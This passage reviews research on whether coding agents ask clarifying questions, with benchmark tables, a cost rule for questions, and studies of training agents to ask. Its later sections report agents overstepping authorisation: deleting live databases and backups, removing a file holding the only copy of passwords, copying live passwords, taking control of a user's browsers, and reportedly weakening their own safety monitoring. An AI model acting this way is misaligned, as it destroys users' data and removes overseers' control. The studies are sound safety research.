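In a second experiment, the agents could ask questions and received either the complete issue or the summary. They worked under one of three versions of the instructions. The mild version told the agent to ask if something important was unclear, the moderate version told it to check for missing information before attempting a solution, and the strong version told it that success depended on having all the details. The table shows how often each agent asked. An ideal agent would ask 100% of the time when given the summary and 0% of the time when given the complete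 issue.

| Model | Mild: vague / complete | Moderate: vague / complete | Strong: vague / complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

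Sonnet 4 did best, correctly deciding whether to ask in 89% of cases when strongly encouraged to ask questions. Llama 3.1 asked about vague and complete issues at nearly the same rate, so its questions don't show that it noticed anything missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it solved about as many ordinary SWE-bench tasks as Sonnet 4. Deepseek-v2 asked less often when it was encouraged more, which the paper doesn't explain.

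Encouraging an agent to ask questions can make it ask more without making it better at judging when to ask. When the encouragement was moderate rather than mild, Sonnet 3.5 asked about far more of the vague issues, but it also began to ask about complete ones.

These figures include only questions asked in the agent's first few steps, so they may leave out agents that study the code before asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that first questions can come much later. In office tasks with missing details, GPT-5.2 asked its first question on average 43% of the way through a session, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on average halfway through.

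### What the gain of 74% measures

Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that agents solved up to 74% more vague issues when they could ask questions than when they had the same issues and no one to ask. This is a relative increase, so a rise in solve rate from 23% to 40%, for example, would be a gain of 74%.

The instructions in this comparison stated that the user had hidden details and required the agents to ask questions, in at most three exchanges. Qwen 3 Coder still skipped the questions, so it needed a separate phase in which it could only ask them. The 74% therefore shows how much the answers helped when an agent got them, so an agent that doesn't ask on its own would gain nothing unless it was made to ask.

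Real users may also be less helpful than the simulated one, which knew which files needed changing and always replied. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) cites warnings from several studies that simulated users can be too cooperative and inflate agents' success.

Even with answers to their questions, all the models solved fewer tasks than they did with the complete issue. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its solve rate on complete issues, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%.

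Some of this shortfall came from poor questions. Llama 3.1 asked 2.6 questions per issue on average, often very general ones. For example, it asked about known workarounds, which the user had no information on. Deepseek-v2 often asked about details of the code that a user would not know. The two Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated how much the agents learned from their questions by comparing numerical representations of the text before and after the answers. Qwen 3 Coder learned the most (0.179) but asked 6.0 questions per issue. Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much (0.171) from 4.0 questions per issue.

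Agents also had problems using the answers they received. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which file to change, got the answer, and then searched the project for that file anyway. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from the user, but Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the tasks and Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8%. That gap may reflect general coding skill as much as the ability to use an answer.

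### Newer models that could ask

Newer models also fail to ask questions they should when they have to decide for themselves whether to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) reports this for agents built on models including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the programming problems were much smaller than a software project.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models on 100 projects drawn from real jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and is told to clarify it with a simulated client. It can ask any number of questions, but only before it starts to build. One copy of the agent then writes the software, while another answers questions about what the client wants, so that what the agent learned can be measured separately from what it could build.

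| Model | Hidden requirements the client stated in full | Share of these the agent explained correctly | Projects that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 249 | 94% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 261 | 92% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 247 | 92% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 212 | 87% | 57% |
| Kimi K3 | 198 | 87% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 201 | 82% | 49% |

The agents understood most of what the client told them, but they stopped asking too early. When they stopped, the client had fully stated only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. These figures understate what the agents knew, because a requirement missing one clause doesn't count as fully stated, and the agents could infer others from the project's files. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on questions about all the requirements, with half credit for incomplete answers.

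Asking questions only partly made up for the missing information. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects with no client to ask, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39%, and 71%, respectively. Asking closed 62% of the gap between no client and complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

### Learning more without building better

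An agent that learns more from the user does not always write better software. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 480 projects to build from scratch in 12 programming languages. Each project began with a vague request, averaging about 276 tokens, while the complete requirements averaged 6,764. The agent could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, but the user could only give answers prepared in advance.

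| Model, in Claude Code | Questions asked, of 16 | Hidden requirements uncovered | Test cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.0 | 69.6% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3 | 73.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 56.3% | 27.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 15.2 | 63.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2 | 57.7% | 21.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 11.3 | 44.3% | 0.8% |

All six models asked many questions when they had a clear way to do so. GLM-5.1 asked the most, but 28% of its questions matched none of the prepared answers. GPT-5.5 uncovered more requirements than Opus 4.8 but passed slightly fewer tests.

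Peng and colleagues used 50 of the smaller projects to find out why. They added every available answer to the initial request, so the agent didn't have to ask. Four of the six models still did worse than with the complete requirements document, although both versions had the missing details. A coherent document may be easier to work from than a list of separate answers.

With other changes to the setup, the test score also did not rise and fall with the share of requirements uncovered. When GLM-5.1 could ask 24 questions instead of 16, it uncovered 71.4% of the requirements instead of 63.8%, but its test score fell from 37.4% to 34.4%, a small drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers put ready-to-run example tests in its workspace, the score rose to 61.8%, although the agent uncovered slightly fewer requirements. The user could already describe the same examples, so the gain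 probably came from the agent being able to run them and see what failed.

The harness also affected the results. GPT-5.5 uncovered slightly more requirements in OpenHands than in Claude Code, but it passed 31.5% of the test cases in OpenHands and 53.3% in Claude Code.

### Requirements the issue never states

An agent can sometimes work out a missing requirement from the project itself instead of asking. Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE-RPG* on 163 tasks from Python and Java projects, with no user to ask. They kept each issue's original wording and used the developers' discussion, accepted fix and tests to identify an average of 4.5 unstated requirements per task.

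In one task, a program wrongly removes spaces from the start and end of text when it imports tab-separated files. The agent must fix this without changing how the program imports comma-separated files, which the issue doesn't mention. The agent could infer this requirement by checking which code the two formats share.

Zhou and colleagues ran six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, in each of three harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. The agents solved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best combination, Kimi K3 in OpenCode, solved 49.7%. A model judge attributed each failure to the earliest stage where the agent went wrong. Missed requirements caused failures in 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the model and harness, and were the most common cause of failure in most combinations.

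The judge agreed with human reviewers on 46 of 50 failed runs. But assigning each failure to the earliest mistake raises the count for missed requirements, because an agent that misses a requirement and also writes faulty code is counted only for the missed requirement. The researchers also drew on the finished fix, so some requirements may be much easier to see with that fix in hand than from the issue and the code alone.

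The harness again made a difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 40% of the tasks in both Codex and Claude Code, but missed requirements accounted for 26.4% of its runs in Codex and 40.5% in Claude Code. Solve rate is therefore not a reliable measure of how well a model fills gaps in its instructions.

### When the user corrects the agent instead

In an interactive session, the agent can also guess first and let the user correct it. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded sessions with real users. After each of the agent's turns, a simulated user decides whether to speak, based on what the original user wanted and when that user stepped in.

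Wu and colleagues counted how often this user had to correct the agent, counting each gentle hint as a fifth of a correction. Claude Opus 4.8 needed the fewest corrections, 1.38 per session, and solved 63% of the tasks. MiniMax-2.7 needed 2.17 and solved 40%. Across the seven models, those that needed fewer corrections tended to solve more tasks (correlation −0.92).

Some of this relationship is built into the measure, because a user has more to correct when the work is wrong. The count also combines coding mistakes with details the user had not yet mentioned, and it leaves out the agent's own questions. So a low count could mean that an agent asked well, guessed well or simply wrote better code. Most of the tasks have clear goals, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that few are ambiguous.

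### Why product logs show more questions

Anthropic's logs seem to contradict the experiments. In those logs, Claude Code stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. On the most complex goals, it asked in 16.4% of turns, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. But Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stop to ask, so the evidence from logs is mixed on how common questions are.

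The percentages also measure different things. Ambig-SWE reports the share of deliberately vague issues on which an agent asked a question, while the logs show the share of all turns in which an agent asked, and many turns need no question. An agent that asked in few turns might have asked every time it needed to, or might have failed to ask most of the times it should have. Anthropic's figure also includes requests for passwords and approval.

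Several real differences may also contribute, and the evidence is strongest for differences in the instructions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues changed only the wording of the instructions, the share of vague issues on which Sonnet 3.5 asked questions rose from 19% to 91%. Benchmark instructions usually tell the agent to reproduce the problem, edit the code and test it, with no step for asking questions.

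Agents often don't ask for missing information even when they have a way to. King and Flanigan gave every agent a tool for messaging a simulated user, but agents with OpenHands' standard instructions seldom used it to seek information. When the instructions encouraged questions, GPT-5-mini's solve rate rose from 34.3% to 54.2%, and GPT-5's from 47.5% to 54.6%.

Models also differ in how often they ask when given the same question tool. In the office tasks of *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. Training is a likely reason, since Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that Qwen 3 Coder's training made it less likely to ask and left it following a fixed benchmark routine.

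The model's age may also matter. With mild encouragement, Sonnet 4 asked about vague issues almost three times as often as Sonnet 3.5. But newer models don't always ask more, since Gemini 3 Flash is newer than both and never asked in its test. The tests with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 explicitly called for questions, so they don't show how often these models would ask by default.

Product features such as Claude Code's question tool and plan mode could also explain part of the difference, but none of these experiments isolated their effect. A direct test would run the same model in Claude Code on the same vague tasks, with the same instructions, and compare results with these features on and off.

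## When is a question worth asking, and how can agents be made to ask better?

A question is worth asking when it is likely to save more work than it takes the user to answer. An agent that asked about everything would miss few requirements, but its user would spend nearly all their time answering. For this reason, *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of clarifying questions, counts excessive or fragmented questions as a burden on the user and scores efficiency as well as coverage.

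### What a question costs and saves

A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, captures the trade-off. The agent should ask when

p × q × R > I

Here p is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, q is the chance that the user's answer settles the question, R is the burden of redoing the work after a wrong guess, and I is the burden of the interruption. The table uses invented numbers, with R and I measured in minutes of delay.

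| | User at the keyboard | User asleep during an eight-hour run | Same run, but the agent asks before the user goes to bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the guess is wrong (p) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that the answer settles it (q) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of redoing the work (R) | 20 | 480 | 480 |
| Expected saving (p × q × R) | 4.8 | 115 | 115 |
| Cost of the interruption (I) | 2 | 480 | 2 |
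| Better choice | ask | guess | ask |

When the user is at the keyboard, asking is worthwhile if the guess has more than a 12.5% chance of being wrong (2 / (0.8 × 20)). When the user is asleep, a question stops the work until morning, so the agent should guess even though a mistake would waste the whole night. Waiting would be worthwhile only if a wrong guess took more than about 33 hours to fix, as it might if the agent deleted data with no backup. The same question is clearly worth asking before the run starts.

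The rule also explains why some questions are better than others. Claude Code's most common reason for stopping is to offer a choice between approaches, which a user can usually settle in a few words, so q is high and I is low. The hardest number to estimate is p, and an agent that doesn't notice a gap in its instructions behaves as if p were zero.

### Why early questions are worth more

An answer can save only the work that the agent hasn't done yet. If the agent has been building on its guess from the start, a question saves an average of 4.8 minutes at the beginning, 2.4 minutes halfway through, and about half a minute at 90%. Since the interruption takes two minutes, asking stops being worthwhile about 58% of the way through.

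Real losses can be steeper. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* found that answers about the goal of an office task lost nearly all their value after the first 10% of the run, while answers about the inputs kept some value until about halfway. After that, asking any kind of question gave worse results than never asking. Lost work alone doesn't explain this. An agent that learns of a mistake late may also patch what it has built when it should start again.

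None of the models in that study usually asked at the best time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically waited until around the middle of a session, which is far too late for a question about the goal. Asking at the first step isn't ideal either, because a few minutes of reading the code may answer the question.

### Scoring the questions a model asks

In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well six models ask clarifying questions. They took complete programming problems and deleted one to three necessary details from each, which gave 419 tasks. For each deleted detail, they wrote a key question and its answer. In each round, the tested model had to either ask one question or write the code. If a judge model matched the question to a key question, the tested model got the answer. Otherwise, it got a reply that nothing was unclear on that point.

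The turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR) measures whether the model asks the key questions early. A key question earns 1 point if the model asks it first, 0.63 if second and 0.5 if third, following the formula 1 / log₂(i + 1) for question number i. Repeated and irrelevant questions earn nothing. The score is the total divided by the highest total possible for that number of key questions. For example, if a task has two key questions and the model asks both after an irrelevant one, it scores (0.63 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.63) = 0.69.

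This measure doesn't penalize a model for stopping too early. A model that asks only one of the two key questions gets a perfect 1, because one question could not have earned more.

Optimal round adherence (ORA) partly makes up for this by scoring the number of rounds:

ORA = 0.5^x, where x = ((n − K) / 0.5K)²

Here n is the number of rounds in which the model asks, and K is the number of key questions plus one for the final coding round. The score falls to one half when n is 50% away from K. With two key questions, a model that asks one scores 0.29 and a model that asks none scores 0.06. But because K includes the coding round and n doesn't, a model that asks exactly two questions scores only 0.73. ORA also doesn't measure what the questions are about, so it makes sense only alongside TKQR.

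The tasks had about 1.65 key questions on average. "Thinking" in the table means that the model deliberated before each response.

| Model | Questions per task | TKQR | ORA | Solved after asking | Solved with complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
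| GPT-5, thinking | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 41.1% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 27.7% | 47.5% |

In these results, models that were better at coding weren't consistently better at asking questions. GPT-5 solved the most problems but asked fewer than half of the questions it needed, and thinking didn't improve Sonnet 4.5's questions. Three of the models asked about two thirds of the missing units of measurement, but no model asked about more than 12.5% of the missing rules for comparing items, such as how to break a tie. When a task had two gaps, even the best model asked about both only 8% of the time.

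These are older models answering short contest problems without tools, but the newer models in *CONTRA* did little better on the same problems. Without special help, GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the key questions, although 59% of the questions it asked were key. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32% of the key questions.

*CONTRA* also proposes a remedy that follows the logic of the cost rule, since a question is useless if its answer wouldn't change the code. The method collects many possible questions and drops those the instructions already answer. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one plausible answer and three that assume another, then runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups reliably give different outputs.

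This raised the share of key questions that GPT-5.5 asked to 37% and slightly lowered its precision. But the share of problems it solved rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%, possibly because it could already guess many of the missing details without asking.

### Scoring the whole conversation

A model can ask sensible questions and still waste the user's time. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, therefore scored the entire exchange. Their tasks are ambiguous factual questions and product searches, not coding. Each has several possible meanings, and a simulated user has one of them in mind. The model can ask up to five times before it commits to a meaning. Its reward is

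reward = 1 if the final meaning is right, otherwise 0 − cost of the model's text − penalties

The penalties apply to failures such as asking questions that don't help separate the possible meanings or asking questions after the meaning is clear. Regret is a reference planner's reward minus the model's reward. The planner is a program that is given the possible meanings and which questions separate them. Normalised regret is regret divided by the planner's gain over the best immediate answer. A model scores 0 if it matches the planner, 1 if it only matches the best immediate answer, and above 1 if it does worse than that.

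| Model | Right meaning | Questioning turns | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning equally often, but Scout's extra questions and text cancelled almost all the benefit of asking. K2-Think's score comes mostly from the penalty for its very long output, so it depends heavily on how much Ta and colleagues chose to penalize text. A different penalty could change the ranking.

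When the simulated user gave contradictory answers, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked more than twice as many questions, and its normalised regret rose from 0.75 to 1.00. In the cost rule, q had fallen so far that asking was no better than answering immediately.

### Giving the decision to a second agent

A coding agent that is busy with a fix may not notice what its instructions leave out. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tried separating the two jobs. They used a vague version of SWE-bench Verified, the kind of task that Vijayvargiya and colleagues had used in Ambig-SWE, and ran their agents in OpenHands. The method works as follows:

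1. A main agent receives the vague issue and begins to explore the code.
2. A second agent, the intent agent, reads the record of the work so far and judges whether necessary information is missing.
3. If it finds a gap, the system puts a question to the user. Otherwise the main agent carries on.
4. The main agent uses the answer in its work, while the intent agent keeps checking for new gaps.

In the single-agent version, the agent has to do all of this itself. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (Vaughan, 2026), an article for Codex users, gives the detailed results.

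| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague issue, no questions | 54.8% | not given |
| Vague issue, single agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Vague issue, main agent and intent agent | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Complete issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Sonnet 4.5, the single agent recovered about 41% of what the missing details had cost, and the pair of agents recovered about 94%.

The pair also chose well when to ask. With Sonnet 4.5, it asked on 68.8% of tasks. On the tasks where it didn't ask, it solved 76.9%, almost the same as the 77.6% solved by the agent without questions, so it lost very little by staying silent. These figures imply that on the tasks where the pair did ask, it solved 66%, compared with about 44% without questions. The pair also timed its questions better, asking 85% of them in the early and middle stages, while the single agent left 44% of its questions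 to the late stage.

Kimi K2.6 reached the same solve rate less efficiently. It asked on 87% of tasks and averaged 8.7 questions, compared with 3.1 for Sonnet 4.5 on the tasks where it asked.

The method may need a real project to work well, because a short problem gives the intent agent little work to observe. When *CONTRA* applied it to the short problems of ClarifyCodeBench, GPT-5.5 asked 20% of the key questions, up from 15%, but 34% of the questions it asked were key ones, down from 59%.

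### Training models to ask

Laboratories publish little about how they train models to ask clarifying questions, so the detailed methods come mainly from academic researchers. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025), an early example, trained a model on examples of unclear problems. The model then asked good questions in 52% of cases, more than twice the rate of the comparison models.

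In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first studied which questions deserve a reward. They removed different kinds of information from SWE-bench issues and estimated how much each kind contributed to success. Details of the error seemed to matter most, followed by guidance on how to make the fix, though the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking. They also compared questions that could be answered from the full issue with questions that couldn't. The answerable ones tended to be about behaviour a user can see, such as an error message, rather than the program's internal state.

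They then used reinforcement learning to train a small model with 8 billion parameters, rewarding it for questions that were relevant, answerable, varied and not redundant. The model asks its questions before a separate coding agent starts work. With its help, the agent solved about as many tasks as it did with GPT-5 asking the questions (36.8%), while the user answered 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. The user was again simulated, and "answerable" meant only that the full issue contained the answer. Real users may know more or less than the issue contains.

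### Learning a user's habits

An agent can also avoid a question by remembering how the user answered it before. For example, "normalise this column" can mean rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1 or expressing them as distances from the average. An agent that remembers that the user always means the second doesn't need to ask.

*Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users who leave out the same kinds of detail in every session. The researchers gave 12 models a vague programming task, either alone or with records of five earlier sessions in which the same user's meaning had become clear. Each model could take up to eight turns.

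| Model | Solved on the first turn: no history / history | Solved within eight turns: no history / history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.3% / 60.3% | 88.0% / 90.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% / 46.7% | 85.3% / 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% / 31.0% | 74.3% / 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.7% / 18.3% | 79.0% / 78.7% |

Across the 12 models, history raised first-turn success by 15.6 percentage points and eventual success by 6.8. It mainly saved turns, about 0.8 per task.

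But much of this gain did not depend on knowing the user. When Xu and colleagues supplied sessions from other users instead, GPT-5.5 solved 29.0% of tasks on the first turn, two points less than with the right user's history. GLM-5.2 benefited more from the right history, solving 46.7% with it and 34.7% with other users' sessions. The models may have learned from any solved session what kind of detail these requests tend to omit.

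How the agent receives the history also matters. With mem0, a general tool that extracts and retrieves facts from past conversations, GPT-5.5's first-turn success fell to 11.7%. It rose to 44.3% when a separate model first checked whether the past sessions consistently settled the new request. If they did, that model pointed to the most useful session; otherwise, it listed what was still unclear.

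However, remembered preferences can become outdated. A commenter on the Hugging Face page for *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* asks for a way to make the assistant forget old preferences so that it doesn't apply them to new problems. The experiment can't show how serious this is, because each simulated user's habits stay fixed. Real users change projects and preferences, and a long, consistent history could make an agent confident in the wrong guess. Checking past sessions for consistency wouldn't catch this, since the old sessions would still agree with each other.

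## What do agents do when they guess instead of asking?

A wrong guess can lead an agent to write code that does the wrong thing or to take an action the user never authorised. Users can usually reject faulty code and ask for another version, but they may be unable to undo an unauthorised action, such as deleting a database. An agent can take such an action and still complete its task.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent at the company PocketOS that was reportedly working on a test environment when it deleted the live database and its backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

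UnderSpecBench measures how often agents do more than the user authorised. It gives Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode harmless but incomplete instructions for operating software systems, such as rolling back a release or silencing an alert. When the agents acted, they overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the product and model.

### One task, 32 instructions

UnderSpecBench has 69 task families, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Within a family, the environment, the tools and the correct action stay the same, and only the wording of the instruction changes. The instructions combine four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of certainty about its target, and two levels of blast radius, meaning how far the damage from a mistake could spread. This gives 32 instructions per family and 2,208 in total.

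One family is about deleting stale branches, which are parallel versions of a project that nobody uses any more. The wording in this table is invented.

| What varies | First level | Last level |
|---|---|---|
| Intended action | "Delete the branch" | "Sort out the branches before the release" |
| Target | "tmp/login-test" | "the old one" |
| Blast radius | "in my practice copy" | "in the project the whole team uses" |

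Suppose a user tells an agent, "Delete the old one in the project the whole team uses". The user means tmp/login-test, but the project also contains tmp/search-test, which belongs to a colleague. A program compares the project before and after the run and checks the differences against a list of what the agent should change and a list of what it must leave alone. These lists define the action boundary. An agent can violate it by acting on something other than the intended object ("wrong target") or by doing something broader or more destructive than necessary ("overscope").

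| What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletes only tmp/login-test | safe success |
| Deletes tmp/search-test instead | wrong target |
| Deletes every branch whose name starts with "tmp/" | wrong target and overscope |
| Forces the deletion of tmp/login-test when an ordinary one would do | overscope |
| Asks which branch the user means | no violation, counted as a question |
| Describes what it would delete and stops | no violation, counted as a deferral |

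A lucky guess therefore counts as a safe success, while a sensible question only avoids a violation.

### Violations by product and model

The agents could act without confirmation in every run.

| Product and model | Acted | Safe success | Violation, all runs | Violation, when it acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
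| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |

DeepSeek V4 had more safe successes and more violations than any other model, because it almost always acted. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

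Asking more questions did not always reduce violations. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, but it committed violations equally often in both. In Codex it had fewer safe successes and fewer deferrals, so the extra questions seem to have replaced harmless outcomes. Ji and colleagues suspect that it asked more because Codex makes asking easier, but they didn't test this. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

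### Which omissions cause violations

The next table pools all five combinations and shows how the results changed from the first to the last level of each kind of omission. The last three columns cover only runs in which the agent acted.

| What varies | Acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Overscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
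| Target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Blast radius | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Vague targets did by far the most harm. This is partly due to the test's design, in which several objects fit the description but only one counts as right, so an agent that acts will often be wrong. Agents still acted in 59.5% of these runs, which is the more informative result.

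Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, probably because "which branch?" is an easy question to ask. A vague goal gives them less to ask about. As the intended action became vaguer, the share of runs in which Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked fell from 63.1% at the third level of vagueness to 49.6% at the last.

Agents were hardly more cautious when told they were working on a shared or live system. But only the wording of the instruction changed, so an agent that inspected its surroundings would have found the same environment either way. Real production systems might make the danger more obvious.

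Overscope rates also varied by the kind of task. They were at most 37.6% for tasks that change one well-defined object, such as a file or a branch, 59.8% for deploying software and directing traffic, and 77.2% for managing infrastructure and monitoring. Tasks in the last two groups often go through shared controls, where a small change can have wide effects. For example, a rule meant to silence one alert may also silence others.

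### Overstepping on everyday tasks

Agents also overstep when the request is simple. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to tidy a folder that contained two junk files, two project files and an old backup holding the only copy of some passwords still in use. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything. A test that only checked whether the junk was gone would have passed this run.

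In *SNARE*, a follow-up study, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found unauthorised actions in 19.5% of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks. In one task, agents had to move a database to a new format, and all four products copied live passwords into files they produced. Because the method favoured scenarios that had already led agents to overstep, and added pressure to do so, the 19.5% is not an estimate of how often agents take unauthorised actions in normal use.

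The two studies disagree sharply about OpenHands. The ranges below cover the different models tested in each product.

| Runs with an unauthorised action | *Overeager Coding Agents* | *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.8–27.7% | 5.4–23.2% |
| Codex | 5.4–13.8% | 6.4–25.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0–16.9% | 4.8–18.4% |
| OpenHands | 0.2–4.5% | 22.6–57.2% |

One likely reason is the scoring. The first study counted only specific forbidden actions, while SNARE also counted any file that the agent added or removed without being asked. An agent that leaves a harmless temporary file in the project fails SNARE's test but not the first study's. Both studies found larger differences between products than between models, but product rankings depend on what counts as overstepping.

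In real use, developers object to this behaviour fairly often, but it seldom does lasting damage. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The agent had gone beyond the request in 10.2% of these episodes, or about eight for every 100 sessions. That share fell over time. These figures exclude problems that developers never noticed, or that they fixed without comment.

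In 90.5% of all the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of these an agent crossed an explicit limit, for example by finalising a release without confirmation.

One common way agents overstepped was to treat a question about the code as permission to change it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a more serious kind of overstepping, in which agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

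### Useful initiative or unrequested action?

It isn't always clear whether an agent has overstepped. The programmer Simon Willison describes a borderline case in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026). He gave Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar, asked it to look for the cause in the project's dependencies (the outside code the project uses), and then left his computer.

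When he came back, the agent was opening windows in his browsers, although he hadn't asked it to. It had written a test page to recreate the bug and found a way to take screenshots of browser windows. The scrollbar appeared only in a dialog that opened with a keystroke, so the agent edited the application's page templates to simulate that keystroke. It also wrote a small web server to collect measurements from the page. When the operating system blocked one method of identifying a window, the agent found another.

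Partway through, a safeguard switched the session to Claude Opus 4.8, which continued with the same techniques and found a two-line fix. The session would have cost about $12 at list prices.

This was arguably useful initiative. Reproducing a display bug in a browser is an ordinary way to find its cause, and the agent tested its fix before reporting it. It also restored a browser setting it had changed. Willison calls the process fascinating to watch.

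On the other reading, Willison had asked for an explanation based on the dependencies, and the agent took control of his browsers, edited templates and ran up a considerable bill for a small fix. He also concludes, "I really need to lock this thing down." He worries most about what such a resourceful agent could do if it followed malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page.

The agent fixed the bug, but it may still have overstepped, depending on whether Willison's request implicitly covered its actions. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu and colleagues count an action as overeager only if it changed something or read sensitive data without the user's explicit or implicit authorisation. A request to investigate a display bug probably covers opening a test page. It less clearly covers taking screenshots of windows on a personal computer, since they may show private information.

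To decide, we would need to know what Willison would have said if the agent had asked first, what it could see in his browsers, and whether it left any changes behind. The answer could also depend on the user. Someone working on a disposable test computer might welcome every step, while someone logged in to a company's live systems might object to the agent opening a browser at all.

### Do clearer instructions, confirmation or narrower permissions help?

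The evidence is strongest for giving agents clearer instructions. Among UnderSpecBench runs in which agents acted, naming the exact target reduced the share with violations from 91% to 32%. Qu and colleagues also tested the effect of stating what the user had authorised, using 76 pairs of Claude Code scenarios that differed only in whether this was stated.

| Runs with an unauthorised action | Scope not stated | Scope stated |
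|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 17.1% | 0.0% |
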